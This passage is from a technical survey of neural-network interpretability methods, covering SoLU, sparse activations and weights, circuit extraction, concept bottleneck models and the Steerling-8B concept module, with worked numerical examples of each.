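In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of neurons that were interpretable rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the 64-layer model it rose only from 33% to 42%, a difference of about five neurons that could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer to recognise. A 16-layer model with the normalisation but without SoLU scored about halfway between the 16-layer models with both and with neither, so the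 normalisation may account for some of the increase.

The normalisation also seems to have allowed superposition to return. The table follows two features through a layer of eight neurons. Both start equally strong, with each feature's squared activations adding up to 16.

| | Input | After SoLU | After normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature on one neuron | one 4, seven 0s | one 3.55, seven 0s | one 2.65, seven −0.38s |
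| Feature across four neurons | four 2s, four 0s | four 0.44s, four 0s | four 1s, four −1s |

After SoLU, the second feature is only a quarter as strong as the first, and someone looking for strong activations would miss it. After normalisation the two are equally strong again, so the rest of the network can use both. The normalisation also cancels the softmax's denominator, so the model would behave identically if each neuron computed x × e^x. Large activations still gain relative to small ones, but part of the suppression exists only in the numbers that the raters saw.

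Elhage and colleagues found signs of this in a neuron that responded to the words "left" and "right". One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the normalisation than before it. The test was informal and the researcher knew which examples were which, but the difference was large.

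They later added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their ratings. A design that pushes a neuron's strong activations to be clean may leave its weaker ones as mixed as before.

### Monosemantic neurons at no extra loss

Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, found a setting where monosemantic neurons do not reduce performance, although SoLU's results suggest that they always do. They generated 512 features, each present in one input out of 64 on average, and mixed them at random into 64 numbers. A network with 1,024 neurons had to recover the features from those numbers. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if a single feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its total response when they switched the features on one at a time.

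Networks trained with different learning rates, which set the size of each weight update, reached the same loss but had very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. At the highest rate, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each.

These neurons had moderately negative biases. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its input before the ReLU, so a negative bias acts as a threshold. If a neuron receives 1 when its own feature is present and 0.2 from interference when it is absent, a bias of −0.3 makes it output 0.7 and zero. Jermyn and colleagues therefore started all the biases near −1 and let them shrink gradually. This produced highly monosemantic networks at every learning rate they tried, although the loss didn't reward monosemanticity. An L1 penalty could make the neurons about as monosemantic, but it hurt performance when it was too strong and left more neurons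 polysemantic when it was too weak.

The result depended on having enough neurons. With 256 to 512 neurons, the more monosemantic networks had slightly higher loss than the others, and with more than 512 they had slightly lower loss. Extra neurons also need more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce it by removing connections at random, but the loss rose so much that ordinary layers were a better use of computation.

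Even the best networks kept a group of very polysemantic neurons, about one per input number (33 for 32 inputs, 65 for 64 and 130 for 128). Together these neurons computed a roughly linear correction that adjusted the network's confidence in its answers.

Jermyn was also among the researchers who later gave up on this approach for language models. Their paper, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), describes training models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This rules out superposition, but individual neurons still responded to several unrelated features.

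Their explanation uses a layer with one neuron that is either on or off. Four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each predicts a different next word. The loss is the average of −ln(probability given to the right word). If the neuron responds only to A, the model gives the right word a probability of 1 when A occurs and ⅓ otherwise, for a loss of ¾ ln 3 = 0.82. If the neuron is polysemantic and responds to both A and B, the model always gives the right word a probability of ½, for a lower loss of ln 2 = 0.69.

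With squared error instead, both arrangements would score 0.5. This may partly explain why Jermyn and colleagues, who used squared error, found monosemantic solutions that did not increase the loss. Language models normally train on cross-entropy, and Bricken and colleagues concluded that changes to the architecture could not make them fully monosemantic.

That conclusion seems too strong for layers with plenty of neurons. Four neurons could represent A to D separately with zero loss, so the example applies only when a layer is too narrow for its features. A real language model may have so many features that every layer of practical size is too narrow, but a wider layer should still reduce the problem.

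### Very wide layers with few active neurons

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) tested this with small language models trained on simple children's stories. The main model had five layers, each with 8,192 feedforward neurons, and a top-k rule allowed only eight of them to be active for each token (a word or piece of a word).

To score a neuron, another language model read passages that activated it, wrote a description, and used the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in each of 20 new examples. Accuracy averaged 87% for the sparse model, compared with 61% for an ordinary model with the same loss and 67% for an ordinary model of the same width. Guessing would give 50%. Most of the gain therefore came from sparsity, although the sparse model needed eight times as many neurons as an ordinary model to reach the same loss.

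Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models in all and estimated that the loss is proportional to

M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

where M is the width of the layer and K the number of active neurons. Cutting K from 64 to 8 raises the loss by about 3%, and making the layer 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase. Nobody knows whether this holds for larger models or more varied text.

The model also had small circuits. For the prompt "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", 11 feedforward neurons were enough to keep the probability of "eat" at 95% of its normal value. Disabling them reduced the probability to a fifth. When the researchers forced a neuron for hunger to a strongly negative value, "eat" became much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely, roughly as the neuron's description would suggest. Fourteen of 15 other prompts had circuits of at most 50 neurons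 that passed the same 95% test, with a median size of 12.

They then trained an ordinary layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. Each neuron in the ordinary layer drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One of these ordinary neurons responded to four unrelated patterns, including body parts and expressions of time. This is fairly direct evidence that squeezing a wide, sparse layer into a narrow one produces polysemantic neurons.

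A top-k rule can harm performance much more when it applies to the residual stream, the list of numbers that all the layers read from and add to. Takahashi, Inaba and colleagues (2025), in *TopK Language Models*, kept only 64 of its entries in every layer except the last two. In their largest model, perplexity, which measures uncertainty about the next token, rose from 9.3 to 11.6. An ordinary model with a third as many layers did better, at 11.2. Accuracy on a set of easy science questions fell from 64% to 33%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four answers. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the models "maintain their original capabilities".

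The constrained entries became more selective in which words activated them, and raising some of them changed the text in predictable ways. Raising one associated with work turned a fairy-tale opening into a story about a power plant, and raising one associated with numbers produced almost nothing but strings of number words.

Sparse layers can also save computation if the model can skip the inactive neurons. Schug (2026), in *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts*, used a small gating network to choose a few neurons from a very large pool, so the biggest models used less than 0.1% of their feedforward parameters on each token. For the same training compute, they had lower perplexity than models with ordinary feedforward layers.

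Schug studied legibility only in a four-layer model trained on children's stories, by looking for tokens that activated similar sets of neurons. The set for "dog" resembled those for other animals, but the closest matches for "wore" had no clear connection to it. This method compares sets of neurons, so it does not show whether single neurons were monosemantic.

The 2026 survey by Gao and colleagues lists several related designs. Codebook Features replaces hidden states with combinations of a few learned vectors, while MoE-X, MONET and MxD divide feedforward layers into many specialised parts, of which only a few are active. The survey gives few numbers for comparing them and notes that researchers have tested most such designs only at small or moderate scale.

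### The ParityTransformer

One drawback of very wide layers is the memory they need. Suppose a model with 1.3 billion parameters re-expresses its residual stream, at every layer, as a few active features from a dictionary of more than 32,000. If the residual stream has 2,048 entries, each feature needs 2,048 learned numbers, which the processor has to fetch from memory whenever the feature is active. Adding these dictionaries would increase the model's total to 4.5 billion parameters.

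*Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* (Mack, Tou and colleagues, July 2026) introduced the ParityTransformer, which calculates the lists instead of storing them. Each feature has a number, written in binary, and each entry of the residual stream has a mask that selects some of the digits. The feature's value at that entry is positive if the selected digits contain an even number of ones, and negative otherwise.

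With four entries, the masks are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Feature 2 is 10 in binary. The number of ones it shares with each mask is 0, 0, 1 and 1, which gives (½, ½, −½, −½). Feature 3 is 11 in binary, and its counts of 0, 1, 1 and 2 give (½, −½, −½, ½). The products of matching entries add up to zero, so the two features do not interfere.

A real dictionary has more features than entries, so some overlap is unavoidable. Mack and colleagues chose their masks using the theory of error-correcting codes, which guarantees an overlap of at most about 0.045 for 2,048 entries, compared with 0.31 between neighbouring features in the pentagon from the first section. The masks are only 22 digits long and fit in the processor's fastest memory.

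A parity bottleneck layer sits in front of each feedforward layer. It first picks the 16 strongest entries of the residual stream, which count as features themselves. Each of these leads to a fixed set of further features, and the layer keeps the best 32 of those. The feedforward layer receives only the combination of these 48 features. Nobody decides in advance what a feature will mean. Mack and colleagues hypothesize that almost any large dictionary with little overlap will acquire interpretable features if only a few can be active at once.

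They trained models with 200 million and 1.3 billion parameters, about the size range of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The table compares their two-level versions with ordinary models that reached about the same loss.

| | 200 million parameters | 1.3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training tokens, ordinary model | 2.1 billion | 3 billion |
| Training tokens, ParityTransformer | 20 billion | 20 billion |
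| Increase in tokens | 9.4× | 6.7× |
| Increase in time per token | 1.5× | 1.2× |
| Increase in total training time | about 14× | about 8× |

Mack and colleagues compared the ParityTransformer's features with those of sparse autoencoders trained on an ordinary model. In one test, they edited a few active features to change the model's answer, for example from "he" to "she". The ParityTransformer needed fewer edits on all three tasks. But the comparison favoured the ParityTransformer, because replacing one feature with another counted as one edit there and two in a sparse autoencoder.

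The researchers also steered the ParityTransformer and the ordinary model towards concepts such as religion or war. The ParityTransformer reached a higher concept score, about 0.23 against 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 2, and its text stayed more fluent. The methods again differed, as the researchers steered the ParityTransformer at every layer and the ordinary model at only one, because they had found that each worked best that way.

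On a standard benchmark, a few of the ParityTransformer's features identified known concepts slightly better than a few autoencoder features (0.80 against 0.79 and 0.77 for two kinds of autoencoder). It also showed almost no absorption, where a general feature fails to activate because a more specific one activates instead. But its features were harder to describe, scoring 0.80 on an automatic test against 0.86 and 0.89 for the autoencoders. So the ParityTransformer's advantage is more that its feedforward layers demonstrably use its features than that the features are clearer.

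Mack and colleagues found that a feature's positive and negative values usually stood for unrelated concepts, so they counted each sign as a separate feature. This is the same as storing f₁ − f₂ in one number, the smallest example of superposition in the first section. One entry in the dictionary therefore still has two meanings, though this does little harm to a reader who knows about it.

### Where the tangle can go

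SoLU's normalisation layer is an example of a more general problem. Training pressure on one part of a network can move tangled features to another part that nobody has constrained or measured.

Takahashi and colleagues did not apply the top-k rule to the last two layers of their models, and neurons there responded to a much wider range of words than those in the constrained layers. In an eight-layer version, exempting these two layers improved perplexity from 19.4 to 16.1, compared with 14.7 for an ordinary model. The free layers may have worked just like ordinary ones, so these results don't prove that the rule moved the tangle into them. If it had, they would be more tangled than the same layers of an ordinary model.

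The ParityTransformer restricts the inputs to its feedforward layers, but not those layers' neurons or outputs, or the attention layers. When Mack and colleagues also tried the bottleneck before attention, they reached a similar loss but found the features less interpretable. The ParityTransformer's advantage was smallest on an editing task about who gives something to whom, which depends mainly on attention. The 12-neuron circuits that Korznikov and colleagues found also leave out the attention layers, so they explain only part of how the model reaches its answer.

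Several measurements could detect whether the tangle has moved elsewhere in the network. Raters can look at weak activations as well as strong ones, and compare the activations they read with what the next layer receives, as Elhage and colleagues did for the "left" and "right" neuron. They can also rate the unconstrained parts of a sparse model the same way, along with the matching parts of an ordinary model with the same loss.

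A more direct test is to delete whatever an explanation ignores. In a SoLU model, for instance, researchers could set the small activations to zero before the normalisation and measure how much worse the predictions become. The features most likely to be in superposition are rare, so the average loss might barely change even if predictions involving them get much worse. The test should therefore include text in which those features appear.

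## Making weights sparse

Even if only a few neurons can be active at once, each is still connected to hundreds or thousands of others, and explaining a neuron may require tracing all of those connections. Some researchers have therefore removed most of the connections by forcing most of a network's weights to be zero. This is called weight sparsity.

The colour-and-shape network from the first section shows why this could help. The tidy version copies each input to its own neuron and then to its own output, so it needs four connections. The tangled version, whose neurons hold (c + s)/√2 and (c − s)/√2, needs eight. Ordinary weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, which is 4 for both networks. The sum of the absolute weights is 4 for the tidy network and 5.66 for the tangled one, so a penalty on that sum favours the tidy network. Unlike with a penalty on activations, this preference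 doesn't depend on how often colour and shape occur together.

However, the tidy network needs fewer connections only because the inputs and outputs already list colour and shape separately. If they listed c + s and c − s instead, the sparsest network would keep colour and shape mixed. Language models read and produce words or pieces of words, which people can understand, so they are promising candidates for weight sparsity.

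### An earlier penalty on connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, introduced brain-inspired modular training. In a brain, long connections cost energy and space, whereas an artificial network pays nothing for them. Liu and colleagues gave each neuron a position on a page and added this penalty to the loss:

λ × Σ (length of connection) × |weight|

Every so often, they also swapped neurons within a layer if this shortened the connections. The swaps don't change the network's behaviour, but they put neurons that work together side by side, where a person can see them.

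In one test, a network had to compute two formulas, each of which used two of the four inputs. After training, its diagram showed two separate parts, one for each formula. The training also reduced performance, by amounts that varied between tasks. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, while the error on another formula rose about elevenfold but stayed small.

Seeing a network's parts did not always explain how they worked together. A network that learned to add numbers modulo 59 split into three modules, and removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. Liu and colleagues compared the modules' cooperation to a majority vote, but a majority vote among three should still work after losing one voter.

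### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The most thorough work on weight sparsity comes from Leo Gao's team at OpenAI. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), they trained small language models on Python code written by versions of GPT-4.

After each ordinary update, their training rule keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring signs, and sets the rest to zero. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights. The model starts out dense, so all its weights can be nonzero, and the fraction shrinks gradually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, it ends at about one weight in 1,000. The updates still cover every weight, so a removed weight can return if an update makes it large enough.

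The rule also applies to the embeddings, which limits the freedom, described in the first section, to mix an embedding's dimensions. The next layer would need many nonzero weights to undo such a mixture. Gao and colleagues also mildly limited activations, allowing a quarter of them to be nonzero at each point. They found that much stricter limits gave a worse trade-off between capability and circuit size.

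The one exception to the sparsity is a dense table that records which token tends to follow which, so that the sparse weights do not have to store these pairs. The table is large, but each entry is easy to understand.

### Finding the smallest circuit

To measure legibility, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of Python code. For example, it may have to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark, or decide whether a variable holds a set or a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit that could perform it.

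The circuit's parts, or nodes, are single neurons, single channels inside an attention head, and single places where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Its edges are the nonzero weights between nodes. Each node has an adjustable number that decides whether it stays in the circuit. If the number is negative, the node's activation is frozen at its average over the training data. A second round of training, which leaves the model's weights alone, adjusts these numbers to minimise

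task loss + k × (number of nodes kept)

where k sets the price of a node. An on-off switch gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the researchers used the slope of a smooth curve in its place. They then looked for the number of nodes at which the task loss was exactly 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer. They repeated the search 256 times with different settings for each model and task, because the results depended heavily on the settings.

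### Closing a string

The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine edges. Two neurons in an early feedforward layer respond to opening quotation marks. The first is positive for both single and double marks, so it detects that a mark is present. The second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones.

Much later, an attention head copies the type of mark to the end of the string. An attention head lets a token collect information from earlier tokens. It gives more weight to tokens whose "key" matches the current token's "query", and what it collects from each one is that token's "value". Here, the detector supplies the key and the type supplies the value, while the query is roughly constant. Suppose the match is 5 for the quotation mark and 0 for nine other tokens. The mark then receives

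e⁵ / (e⁵ + 9) = 0.94

of the attention, so the last token receives almost exactly the mark's type, and the model chooses the matching one.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues therefore hope that someone could find such a circuit without knowing the task in advance. They also checked what its nodes do across the training data and found that only some had a single meaning everywhere.

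### Counting brackets, and predicting mistakes

In another task, the model must close a list with one bracket if the list is flat and two if it is nested. The circuit begins with a detector for open brackets. One attention head averages the detector's value over all the tokens so far, and a second head checks whether the average is high enough to indicate a nested list.

The average depends on the length of the context as well as the number of open brackets, so Gao and colleagues could predict when the model would fail. For example, if the threshold is 0.15 and the context is ten tokens long, a flat list with one open bracket averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so the model gets both right. If the nested list grows to 20 tokens, its average falls to 0.1 and the model should treat it as flat. If a two-token comment with a stray open bracket comes before the flat list, the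 average rises to 2/12, or about 0.17, and the model should treat the list as nested.

The complete model and the extracted circuit both made both kinds of mistake. This is a demanding test of legibility, because the explanation predicted behaviour that nobody had used to construct it. Dense models of similar ability also made the mistake on long lists. They may use a similar mechanism, though long lists could confuse a small model for other reasons.

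The bracket circuit was harder to isolate than the string circuit. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out components with another 1,217 edges because they seemed redundant. They also rescaled two nodes by hand to compensate for missing parts. They could only partially explain the circuit for a third task, tracking a variable's type. They had chosen all three tasks because the circuits looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day.

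### Circuit size as a measure

At any given task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with similar loss on the training data. When Gao and colleagues removed a circuit and left the rest of the model in place, performance on the task collapsed, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero made circuits smaller but predictions worse. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. This is plausible because a wider model has more places to put the same number of connections. Specifying which one million weights are nonzero takes about 4.7 million bits if the model has ten million weights, and about 8.1 million bits if it has 100 million.

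Other results are less encouraging. Training for longer improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger. The researchers also tested whether a circuit would still work if each node could take only two values, which would make it easier to describe. Models with more nonzero weights tended to do better on this test but had larger circuits, so which model was more legible depended on the measure used.

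Another problem with counting edges is that sparse training could reduce the number of edges without reducing the number of parts. If ten neurons all feed another ten, there are 100 edges. If training removes all but 30 of them, a reader may still have 20 neurons to understand.

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, found this pattern in image classifiers. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of a trained model's weights, then trained it further to recover some of the lost accuracy. The circuits that recognised particular classes then had about a third or a ninth as many weights, respectively, but slightly more nodes. The result may not hold for OpenAI's models, which had far fewer nonzero weights and became sparse during their original training, but it shows that a low edge count is weak evidence on its own.

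The best evidence on this question comes from Jacob Drori's 2026 replication, *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*. Drori trained models on simple English stories and measured circuit size in nodes instead of edges. Sparse models had smaller circuits than a dense model on two of three tasks. On the third, predicting whether a sentence ends in a question mark, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin. So the improvement seems to be real, but it may vary a lot between tasks.

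### Circuits that the model may not use

Drori also found that the search for small circuits can give misleading answers. In one task, the model had to follow a name with "he" or "she". Drori then searched for a circuit that did a nonsense version of the task, producing "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found one with about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, even though there was no reason for the model to contain such a circuit. It is somewhat reassuring that the real task needed only about ten nodes.

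A commenter on Drori's post, who had seen similar problems in related work, suggested how this can happen. Suppose three nodes add 3, −2 and −1 to the score for a word. These contributions cancel out in the full model, but a search that removes the two negative nodes finds a "circuit" for that word. The commenter recommended testing circuits by removing random or deliberately awkward subsets of the other nodes instead of all of them at once.

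Some nodes also changed meaning when the search removed the rest of the network. One node distinguished questions from other sentences in the extracted circuit but not in the original model, so a clear explanation of the circuit could still be wrong about the model.

Another test used sentences like "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the right continuation is "him". During the search, the two names always had different genders, so a circuit could find the answer by using the first name's gender, as it should, or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. Drori ran the search 100 times and kept the 77 circuits that did well enough on these sentences. When both names had the same gender, many of these circuits gave the right answer almost no probability. The full model was right in 81% of those cases, so it must have worked differently from the circuits that failed.

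These results are stronger evidence against the search method than against sparse training. Drori also removed nodes by setting them to zero, whereas OpenAI froze them at their averages. Zeroing usually gave smaller circuits, but Drori suspects that averages would have given more faithful ones, and that the pronoun circuit would then have needed about 100 nodes. OpenAI's bracket circuit passed a stronger test by predicting mistakes in the full model. But it is one of only three circuits the team examined closely, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits do not meet the strictest standards of faithfulness.

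### Explaining single weights

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied one nonzero weight at a time instead of searching for circuits. They asked whether a short description could capture when each weight matters across the whole range of training text.

They first set the weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model looked at these places and proposed up to 100 rules, written as short programs, for when the weight matters. To score a rule, the researchers removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied, and calculated

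recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − normal loss) / (loss without the weight − normal loss)

They then ran the opposite test, keeping the weight active only where the rule did not apply. Suppose removing a weight completely raises the loss by 0.0010. If the loss rises by 0.0001 when the weight stays active only where the rule applies, the recovery is 0.9. If it rises by 0.0009 in the opposite test, the recovery there is 0.1. To pass, a rule needed a recovery of at least 0.75 in the first test and at most 0.25 in the second, and it could apply to no more than half of all tokens.

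The table shows the percentage of nonzero weights whose rule passed on new text. The last column counts only weights that passed reliably across ten separate samples.

| Model | One new sample | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori, sparse | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Drori's two models provide the most informative comparison, because they had the same architecture and training data. Weights that passed were about six times as common in the sparse model as in the other. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects passed in the sparse models.

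One weight in OpenAI's model mattered only at the words "import" and "from". The weights into a neuron can also be more specific than the neuron itself. One neuron responded to numbers, and several of its nine nonzero input weights were specific to narrower groups, such as numbers with one, two or three digits.

Most of the nonzero weights still failed the test. The rules could refer only to nearby tokens, so they could not express ideas like "this phrase is about a person". Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their figures as a lower bound. The percentages also changed by up to about 30 points depending on which language model wrote the rules, although the order of the four models stayed the same. A successful rule describes when a weight matters, but not what it does.

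### What sparsity costs

According to Gao and colleagues, weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run.

Sparse models are inefficient partly because of the hardware. Graphics processors get most of their speed from units that multiply solid blocks of numbers. In a sparse model the nonzero weights are scattered, so these units spend most of their time multiplying by zero. A program can skip the zeros by using the processor's other units, but on Nvidia's H100 those perform about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the block units. The team found skipping zeros worthwhile only when fewer than 1% of the weights were nonzero, and their training procedure could not yet take advantage of it. They expect better software to reduce the inefficiency but not eliminate it.

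Gao and colleagues also could not scale their models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. In the harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also had other functions, though less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a model, or that their models were too narrow to avoid it.

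The team does not expect anyone to build leading models this way. leogao (2025) announced the work in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* and set a longer-term goal of a fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Leo Gao also wrote in *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that having to train a new model is a drawback, but that the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

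### Bridges to a dense model

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense one that already exists. Gao and colleagues tried this by training a sparse model with connections, called bridges, to an already trained dense model. Before each attention or feedforward layer, one part of a bridge converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another part converts them back.

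In addition to next-token prediction, the researchers trained each bridge to translate activations accurately and the combined system to match the dense model's predictions when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other. They trained only on runs that switch once, because the number of possible combinations doubles with every layer.

They then tested whether a change in the sparse model would carry over to the dense model. In the string task, they chose a channel that represented the type of quotation mark and calculated how its value would change if the mark were single instead of double. They translated this change through the bridge and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change made it treat a line of code ending in "return True" more like one ending in "while True", but the effect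 was weaker.

These are early results. The team chose both channels by hand, and the dense model had only four layers. The tests show that some of the sparse model's channels correspond to something the dense model uses, but not that the two models work the same way throughout. The bridged sparse model also has to be trained from scratch for each dense model, so the method still requires the compute for sparse training, though it might be practical for a narrow set of important behaviours.

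### Adding sparsity after training

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests two ways to overcome the inefficiency of training sparse models. One is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models, and the other is to find more efficient ways to train for interpretability. Other researchers have since made progress on the first.

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, replaced each weight matrix W in a finished model with a product of two sparse matrices:

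W ≈ AB

The numbers passed from A to B act as new units, each connected to a few inputs and a few outputs. When all 48 attention and feedforward matrices in GPT-2 Small were decomposed this way, the errors added up and the loss was 3.90. Training the nonzero values a little further lowered the loss to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. The decomposition used 20.6 million tokens of text and the sparse model used 2.9 billion, not counting the text GPT-2 was originally trained on.

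On two of four tasks, the two methods gave circuits of similar quality. On the other two, removing the decomposition's circuit did harm, while removing the sparse model's circuit did little or none. This seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that its circuits were necessary. But Yan and colleagues chose nodes by estimating each one's separate effect on the answer, and OpenAI had found that a similar method gave much worse circuits than its learned search. Their sparse model also kept about a third of its weights, far more than OpenAI's sparsest models.

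They also tested larger models, including one with 27 billion parameters, but replaced only one matrix in each. The method makes connections sparse but doesn't give every unit a single meaning. Of six units they examined from a circuit for comparing numbers, four seemed to concern numbers or quantities, and the other two concerned grammar or names.

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) removed connections between tokens while leaving the weights dense. An attention head normally lets each token draw at least a little information from every earlier token. The researchers took models that had already been trained, added a gate to each of these connections, and trained the models further to open as few gates as possible while keeping the loss below a chosen limit.

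In a model with 7 billion parameters, only 0.44% of the connections stayed open. The loss rose from 2.25 to about 2.29, and the model kept most of its performance on standard benchmarks. The method reduced performance far less than OpenAI's did, on a much larger model. Circuits for particular tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges but at most four times fewer attention heads, so the result again depends heavily on the measure used. The gates make it easier to see which tokens exchange information, but they do not simplify the information itself, and the neurons in the feedforward layers could be as polysemantic as before.

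## Routing a language model through named concepts

Researchers who make activations or weights sparse have to work out afterwards what each part means. To build a concept bottleneck model, researchers instead choose the concepts first, label the training data with them, and make the model base its predictions on them. By the theorem of Locatello and colleagues described earlier, no method can recover the information in these labels from unlabelled data without further assumptions.

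### Concept bottlenecks and leakage

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh and colleagues (2020) made predictions through named concepts in two tasks, grading knee arthritis and identifying bird species. In the bird task, one network estimates features such as wing colour from a photograph, and a second network names the species from those estimates alone. If the first network gets a feature wrong, a person can correct it before the second network predicts the species. Koh and colleagues found that such corrections improved accuracy substantially.

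*Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) describes two ways to train the pair. In independent training, the second network learns from the correct feature values. In joint training, it learns from the first network's estimates, and the two networks share one loss that penalizes errors in both features and species.

Joint training encourages the first network to encode extra information in its concept values. Suppose two species both have striped wings. The first network could output 0.95 for "striped" for one species and 0.85 for the other. Both values count as "striped", and the loss for the feature barely rises, from 0.05 to 0.16. But the second network can use the difference to distinguish the species, even though the value is supposed to describe only the wings. This is called leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) says it makes a model harder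 to interpret and to correct. Someone who changes 0.85 to 1 because the wings are clearly striped also erases the information about the species.

*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) gives an example of a concept named "young" that encodes the name of a basketball team. Such leakage is easy to miss because it doesn't lower accuracy. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for it by shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures and retraining the model. The shuffled labels contain no information about the pictures, so a model that can still classify the pictures must be passing information through the concept layer in some other way.

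Independent training and rounding each concept to yes or no both reduce leakage, though *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) notes that some leakage can remain even with yes-or-no values. Both can also lower accuracy if the list of concepts omits something the task needs. Many designs therefore add a side channel that lets information bypass the concepts. The 2026 survey by Gao and colleagues describes side channels as trading some fidelity for capability, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) treats them as a direct route for leakage.

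A side channel can make a leakage score look better. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), one design scored almost zero for leakage because it predicted the label from the picture rather than from its concepts.

### A library of 33,732 concepts

This is harder with language models, because no list of concepts could contain everything needed to predict the next word. The largest attempt so far is Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters. In its release announcement, *Steerling-8B* (2026), Guide Labs describes it as the first interpretable model that can trace any token it generates to its input, to human concepts and to its training data. Most of what follows comes from Madsen, Ismail and colleagues' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026). They work for Guide Labs, which offers the model through Clarity, a product it introduced in June 2026, so they have a commercial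 interest in the results.

Madsen and colleagues automated the labelling of text with concepts. A language model first attached descriptive tags to 44 million short passages, producing about 14 million different tags. The researchers sorted the tags into 80,000 clusters and discarded the incoherent ones. A language model then named the remaining clusters, and the researchers merged near-duplicates. The final library has 33,732 concepts, mostly topics, with a few labels for tone and other properties. A smaller network learned to assign these concepts and labelled 1.5 trillion tokens of text.

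The names seem reasonable. In a small study, people who saw only the words most typical of each concept found a recognisable concept in 55% of cases and rated 17% as incoherent. In another round, people rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names that other people had written and 2.72 or less for the names of similar concepts.

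The labels on the text itself are noisier. A language model rated the labels' relevance to passages the labelling network had not trained on, and the average was 2.94 out of 5, where 3 means "moderately present".

### The concept module

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens instead of always predicting the next one. Its transformer has 32 layers and produces a hidden state h, a list of 4,096 numbers, for each token. An ordinary model would send h straight to the output layer. Steerling-8B first splits it into three parts:

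h = k + u + ε

The known part, k, is a weighted sum of embeddings, one for each concept in the library. The weights are the concepts' activations, which lie between 0 and 1. The unknown part, u, has the same form but uses 101,196 further concepts whose meanings nobody chose. The residual, ε, is what remains.

The output layer is linear, so the score, or logit, of any word y splits in the same way:

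logit of y = k · W_y + u · W_y + ε · W_y

where W_y is the output layer's list of weights for that word. The first two terms split further into one contribution per concept. Suppose the word "court" gets 1.8 from a concept for legal proceedings, 0.3 from one for tennis, 1.5 from the unknown concepts and 0.4 from the residual, for a total of 4.0. If someone switches off the legal concept and leaves the rest alone, the logit falls to exactly 2.2. The odds of "court" against any word that the concept doesn't affect fall by a factor of e^1.8, or about six.

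So for this last step, a person can predict the effect of a change before making it, which is a real advantage over most of the methods in earlier sections. But the exactness doesn't show that the parts mean anything, which depends on training. The residual is defined as h minus the other two parts, so the three always add up to h. Even if a broken module assigned 50 to the known concepts, −30 to the unknown ones and −16 to the residual, these would still add up to the score of 4.0 exactly.

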